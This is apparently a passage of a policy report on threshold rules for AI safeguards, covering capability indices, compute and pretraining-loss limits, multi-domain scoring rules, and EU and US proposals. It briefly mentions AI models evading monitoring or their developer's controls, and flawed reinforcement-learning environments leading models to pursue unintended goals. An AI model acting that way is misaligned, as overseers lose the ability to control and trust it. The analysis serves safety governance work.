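Averaging tiers causes the same problem. If each tier counted for one point, OpenAI's three different ratings for Astra would average to High. Safeguards chosen for that average would be too weak for cyber and unnecessary for AI self-improvement.

Bundled safeguards can fail even when the tests are accurate. Anthropic's first policy gave each model one overall level and a single package of protections. Some protections, such as keeping thieves from copying a model's weights, help in every domain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving weight security as one of the main reasons for delaying the company's next model.

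Other protections suit only one danger. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop anyone from using the model to hack. Filters on customers' questions also don't slow research by staff, so protections against runaway AI research have to work inside the company, often before release. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. That wait doesn't prevent misuse by customers.

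Suppose again that biology and cyber capabilities correlate at 0.8, with both thresholds at the median. If only biology triggers the bundle, 20% of the models that need cyber safeguards get none. If either domain triggers it, every dangerous model gets the safeguards it needs, but about a third of the models with the bundle also get safeguards for a domain where they fall below the threshold, which could hinder legitimate biologists or security researchers.

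### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Act then classifies the model as having systemic risk and requires its provider to assess and reduce severe risks. Compute is only a first filter, because the provider can contest the classification and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

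Compute has an advantage over any capability test because a company can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can act before a dangerous ability exists. But compute measures an input to training, and its relationship to the resulting model's abilities keeps changing.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that frontier AI laws largely assume that more advanced capabilities will come from larger-scale pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, but the other methods still matter, so Caputo's objection holds.

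Compute thresholds can also miss capable models that are trained efficiently. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A threshold of 10²⁶, ten times the EU's, would have missed these models.

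The amount of compute used in training also doesn't show which domains a model is capable in. The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro differed in hacking ability because of the choice of data, which isn't reflected in a count of operations. Retraining a small filtered model on biology text takes too little compute to push it over any legal threshold.

### Judging the pace of progress with an index

A capability index comes closer to what policymakers care about because it measures finished models. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge how fast its models are improving. A doubling of that pace can be enough to cross the company's AI research threshold.

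A claim that the pace of progress has doubled assumes that every point on an index represents the same amount of capability, which ranking models does not require. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is short of a doubling. But if each point in the later period represented 10% more capability than an earlier point, the acceleration would be 109%, which is more than a doubling.

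The result also depends on the measure and the dates. Epoch notes that progress on METR's test of task length sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. When Anthropic analysed its own index after building Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast, slightly less than a doubling, if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, announced days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend.

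A general index can also hide acceleration in one domain. If an index weighted five domains equally, and the pace of progress tripled in cyber but stayed the same in the other four, the index would rise only 1.4 times as fast. A rule that triggered when the index's pace doubled would miss the change. Epoch's general index would probably show even less of the acceleration, because it includes almost no cyber benchmarks.

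### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should use a different number, pretraining loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, November 2026). Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

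Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the same log-loss that researchers use to compare IRT fits, averaged over the tokens of a text that the model hasn't seen. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI puts the log perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

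In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan uses for OpenAI's models:

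| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

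According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a low loss is evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. This is a problem for safety because a developer that wants to skip further precautions needs evidence that a model can't do something dangerous.

Kaplan also argues that a company could game the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might struggle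 to detect subtler ones or to decide whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models pursue unintended goals. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore slow progress from pretraining but increase the risk from reinforcement learning.

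Loss figures from different companies aren't yet comparable either. OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, while Anthropic uses its own data and units. Even on the same text, a model's loss depends on how it divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, so that each has a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

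A shared dataset would still have to cover the right subjects. Rathi and Radford's filtered model did very badly on medicine but about as well as an unfiltered model in most other subjects. Measuring its loss on code would not have revealed that gap. A company could also add virology to its training data without much changing how well the model predicts code.

The history of OpenAI's models gives each side some support. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Over that period, a limit just below GPT-4.5's loss would have restrained almost nothing. In 2026, however, loss fell quickly as capabilities rose, so a limit set now could hold back a major source of progress.

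### What a single limit can still do

Regulators can easily check a single number, and companies have less room to dispute it than a long written case that a model is safe. Larsen and colleagues make this comparison and still support a loss limit, even though it could be gamed. A number can also help with planning. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested forecasts that first predict a general score, such as the first principal component of benchmark results, and then use it to predict how well models will work as agents.

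The number chosen as a threshold matters less if the aim is to slow progress overall. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. A limit can do this regardless of whether models cross the cyber or biology threshold first, as long as it slows progress in every domain that matters.

Suppose a model scores 50 in both cyber and biology, and the threshold in each is 60. Without a limit, each release adds 10 points in both domains, 8 from general training and 2 from specialised training, so the next release reaches both thresholds. Now suppose a limit stops the general gains, and the developer puts all its specialised effort into cyber, which adds 4 points per release. The model crosses the cyber threshold after three releases, with 62 in cyber and 50 in biology. The limit has delayed the cyber threshold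 by two releases and the biology threshold by more, without anyone having to know which would come first. But it has also made the two abilities diverge, so the average score is only 56 when the model crosses the cyber threshold and doesn't reveal the crossing.

The delay could also be temporary. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If someone lifts or breaks the limit, capabilities could jump. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still expect the limit to do more good than harm, because it would gain time and give companies a standard to improve.

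Limits on how companies use new models avoid some of these problems but still need a measure of capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. If the law defined "significantly more capable" by a general index, it might not cover a model that had improved mainly at AI research, even though the waiting period is meant for such models. Kaplan would track general capability after training, along with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures fit the aim of preventing uncontrolled self-improvement, but they would not show whether a model had crossed a biology threshold.

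## Threshold rules that work with several dimensions

If a single score can't show which models are dangerous, developers need a rule that turns several scores into a decision about safeguards. Different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same scores. Here are three invented models, each scored from 0 to 100 in three domains:

| Model | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
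| A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 85 | 50 | 60 |

Model A is a hacking specialist, B is an all-rounder, and C is strongest in biology. The threshold is 60 for each domain score and for the average. The developer is also worried about a model attacking a company network without human help. This takes a score of only 50 in both cyber and autonomy, because even moderate hacking skill is more dangerous when nobody has to supervise the attack.

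| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest domain: act if any score reaches 60 | Act | Don't act | Act |
| Weighted sum: act if the average reaches 60 | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| Every skill: act if the model has both skills for the attack | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| Separate thresholds: add safeguards for each domain that reaches 60 | Cyber safeguards | No safeguards | Biology safeguards |

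The highest-domain rule catches both specialists. But if it triggers a single package of safeguards, A gets protections against biological misuse that it doesn't need. Separate thresholds catch the same two models and match each model's safeguards to the danger it poses. Both rules miss B, which is below every threshold but can run the attack without help.

The average misses A, and changing the weights only makes it miss a different model. If cyber counts double, A's score rises to 60 and C's falls to 56, so the rule now flags A, which is strong in cyber, but misses C, which is strong in biology.

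### Lessons from examinations

Examiners have long had to choose between compensatory scoring, which adds up the marks, and conjunctive scoring, which requires candidates to pass every part. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the example of a test with pass marks of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra has the required total of 56, and so passes under compensatory scoring but fails under conjunctive scoring.

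Zieky and Perie think letting strong scores offset weak ones makes sense in many school subjects, but not in English tests for language learners, because reading well doesn't make up for being unable to speak. Dangerous capabilities are more like language skills, since being bad at biology doesn't make a model worse at hacking.

Under the highest-domain rule, a high score in one domain is enough to require safeguards. An exam board applies the equivalent rule when it withholds a licence after one failed part, except that the trigger is a low score, since high scores are a concern only in the dangerous-capability test.

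One advantage of compensatory scoring is that chance affects it less. Suppose each of model B's scores has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 points. At least one of the three scores would then reach 60 by luck in 40% of test rounds, while the average would do so in 4%.

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) measured this weakness among 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written exams and one practical exam. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, where 1 means no measurement error. But the agreement between the overall pass/fail results and the students' true standard was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low failure rates make such decisions less reliable, and only seven students failed any of the exams.

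Students could also repeat each exam twice. Möltner and colleagues estimated that, if students learned nothing between attempts, only about half of those below the required standard would fail overall. A developer who keeps retesting a flagged model until it scores below the threshold would likewise let dangerous models through.

Some licensing exams combine the two rules. They require a passing total and also sufficient competence on one item or a small set of items, according to *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017). An equivalent AI rule would require action if the average reaches 60 or any domain reaches 80. This would catch A and C with fewer false alarms than a threshold of 60 in each domain, but it would miss a model that scores 75 in cyber and 30 in each of the other two domains.

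### How threat models supply the rule

The right rule depends on what an attacker needs from the model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers start with the decision they have to inform, describe the threats that matter for it, work out which capabilities those threats depend on, and only then set thresholds. It suggests prioritizing capabilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, cover the hardest part of the work, or let attackers operate on a much larger scale.

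The main example is a software developer who works at a critical facility and wants to attack it. The developer can already program and knows the site, so a model adds little by writing ordinary code or researching the target. But the developer may not be able to move between machines on the network without alerting standard security software, so testers should measure whether the model can help with that.

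A missing ability therefore protects people only if the attacker can't supply it. For the attack on a company network, three kinds of attacker would need different things from a model:

| Attacker | What the model must supply | A is enough | B is enough | C is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither skill | 50 in cyber and 50 in autonomy | No | Yes | No |
| Can run an operation but can't hack | 50 in cyber | Yes | Yes | No |
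| Has hacking tools and wants to attack many companies at once | 50 in autonomy | No | Yes | Yes |

Model A's lack of autonomy protects only against attackers who can't direct the operation themselves. Someone who already has hacking tools could still use Model C, despite its weakness at hacking. Attackers could also combine the two models, because A has enough cyber skill and C has enough autonomy.

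Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* turns this reasoning into a general rule. A threat can usually be carried out with any of several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets the requirements for any one combination. A model that can only write convincing phishing messages is irrelevant to the risk of a fully autonomous attack on a large company's network, but that risk changes dramatically if the model can also exploit flaws and move through the network, even at a basic level.

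We can write the rule as a formula. If xₖ is the model's score in skill k, and cᵣₖ is the score that route r requires in that skill, then

M = max over routes r of [min over skills k in r of (xₖ − cᵣₖ)]

The developer acts if M is zero or more. The minimum corresponds to the weakest skill on each route, and the maximum to the route where the model is best placed. With the three routes in the table, M is 40 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the developer should protect against all three, although B and C only just meet the threshold. The highest-domain rule is a special case in which every route needs only one skill.

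The formula can miss a danger if the list of routes is incomplete. For example, C looks safe if nobody thinks of the attacker who brings hacking tools. Separate domain thresholds are a useful backstop because they can catch a very strong specialist even when nobody has worked out how an attacker would use it.

### Turning test results into levels

To apply these requirements, testers need a level for each skill. Irregular groups its tests by difficulty, runs each one several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

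The success rate chosen as the threshold can greatly affect a model's level. In Irregular's FrontierCyber results, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are both between Hard and Elite at a threshold of 10%, although Astra solved more than twice as many Hard challenges. At 20%, Astra is still between Hard and Elite, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reach Easy. At 35%, Astra's level could be Easy or Hard, because its success rate is above 35% on Easy and Hard challenges but below it on Medium ones.

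Irregular accepts that a single level loses information but considers one necessary for many decisions. The threat model can help testers choose the success rate required for a level. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a particular target on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A required rate of 10% is too high if the attacker can keep trying, and may be too low if the attacker will be caught after a single failure. More attempts don't help if the 10% is an average across targets, with the model always breaking into one in ten and never into the others.

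### More tests, more false alarms and less comparability

Profiles take more work to measure than a single score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, to measure how much the AI adds to what people can already do. With four threats and three kinds of attacker, a developer would need 24 groups of people, 12 with the AI and 12 without it, plus four tests of the AI alone.

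More tests also mean more false alarms. If five tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance is lower if the errors tend to occur together, for instance because all the tests use the same software.

A developer could bring the total false-alarm rate back to about 5% by allowing each test a rate of only 1%, but the tests would then miss dangerous models more often. Suppose the false-alarm rates are set for a harmless model just below the threshold, and a dangerous model's true score is two standard errors above it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the dangerous model 64% of the time, and a test with a 1% rate would catch it only 37% of the time.

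Vaccaro and colleagues argue against strict corrections of this kind because missing a catastrophic danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest reporting results both with and without the correction. They also want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase in what people can achieve.

The relative costs imply a rule for when to act. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is now the cost of missing a danger, acting is cheaper on average when

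p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. But Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests could restrict useful models and erode trust in the tests before a real danger appears.

Detailed threat models also make developers harder to compare. One company might call a model safe because it assumed the attacker was a lone novice, while another calls the same model dangerous because it assumed a well-funded team. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or specify them inconsistently. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Vaccaro and colleagues found that leading companies also use incompatible tasks,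 criteria and ways of reporting.

Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the score for each skill along with the verdict. Outsiders can apply all four rules to models A, B and C because they have the scores. If they knew only that A's developer considered it safe, they couldn't tell whether averaging had hidden a high hacking score.

### Screening with a margin

Developers can still avoid some testing if they use a single general score to choose which models to test, rather than to judge which are safe, and set the cutoff well below the level that worries them. Suppose general scores have a 0.9 correlation with biology ability, and a model counts as dangerous if its biology ability is more than one standard deviation above average. If a developer tests only models whose general scores are also more than one standard deviation above average, it will miss 27% of the dangerous models.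 Lowering the cutoff to the average reduces that to 0.4%, but the developer then has to run biology tests on half of all models instead of 16%.

A margin helps less when the correlation is weaker. At a correlation of 0.68, the same change reduces the missed share from 49% to 9%, which may still be too high.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more targeted screen. Researchers would use older models to fit a weighted sum of public benchmark scores that predicts how much a model helps people do harm. Developers would then reserve trials with people for spot checks and for models whose predicted effect exceeds a limit. This rule is compensatory, so it could miss a model with an unusual specialty if low scores elsewhere offset its high ones. It also depends on good trial data, and Vaccaro and colleagues consider most existing studies too small or poorly controlled.

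Any screen can become unreliable when training methods change, so developers need to re-estimate the correlations, H and the number of dimensions on new models. This requires running the full suite on some models that the screen would have cleared. Suppose a screen clears 40 models from several companies, and four of them are dangerous. If developers fully test ten of the 40 at random, they have a 70% chance of testing at least one of the four. If they find dangerous models that the screen cleared, they can widen the margin or stop skipping the harder tests.

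### The rules in current codes and bills

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to help show they comply with the AI Act, mainly uses separate thresholds for different risks. Its safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company can proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for things like incomplete testing and later improvements.

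A low risk in one domain therefore can't cancel out an unacceptable risk in another. Companies can catch a model like B when they judge overall risk, but the Code doesn't prescribe a formula for that judgement. The Code also lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk, which matters for combinations like A and C.

The Code reduces a company's duties, for example by waiving external testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must not score higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or minor differences, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. Companies make this comparison separately for each risk. If B had already been assessed as safe, C might qualify for lighter duties on cyber but not on biology.

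The Code also exempts companies from applying its protections against theft to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model with public weights, but it doesn't explain how to compare uneven profiles. If C's weights were public, A would be inferior by its average score, and its developer could leave it without these protections even though it is the best of the three at hacking. If "inferior" means weaker in every domain, A would not be exempt. The Code's instruction to interpret its provisions in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk favours this stricter reading.

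According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable under the Code, but they have to define their tiers in advance. This prevents them from moving a threshold just before a release, but it doesn't make one company's tiers comparable with another's. Companies also have to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are becoming inadequate. They could re-estimate H at the same time, but a year may be too long because OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber in about seven months.

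The main US federal proposals mostly leave the choice of rule to regulators or evaluators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal standards. Its sponsors describe it as a floor that states can exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks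 and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft bill with a more specific rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account of the confidential text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

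Any one of these dangers would be enough, as under the highest-domain rule, but the threshold is an amount of harm rather than a test score. This puts different domains on a common scale, though evaluators would still need threat models to estimate the expected harm from a model's capabilities. Under the wording Politico quotes, a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would not qualify unless one of the listed dangers was also involved.

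The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Regulators would have to decide which capabilities to measure. If they limited only the growth of an average across domains, a company could stay within the limit while its models improved rapidly at hacking. Separate limits for each domain would prevent this but require repeated testing in every domain. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to halt dangerous models in an emergency would start almost immediately.
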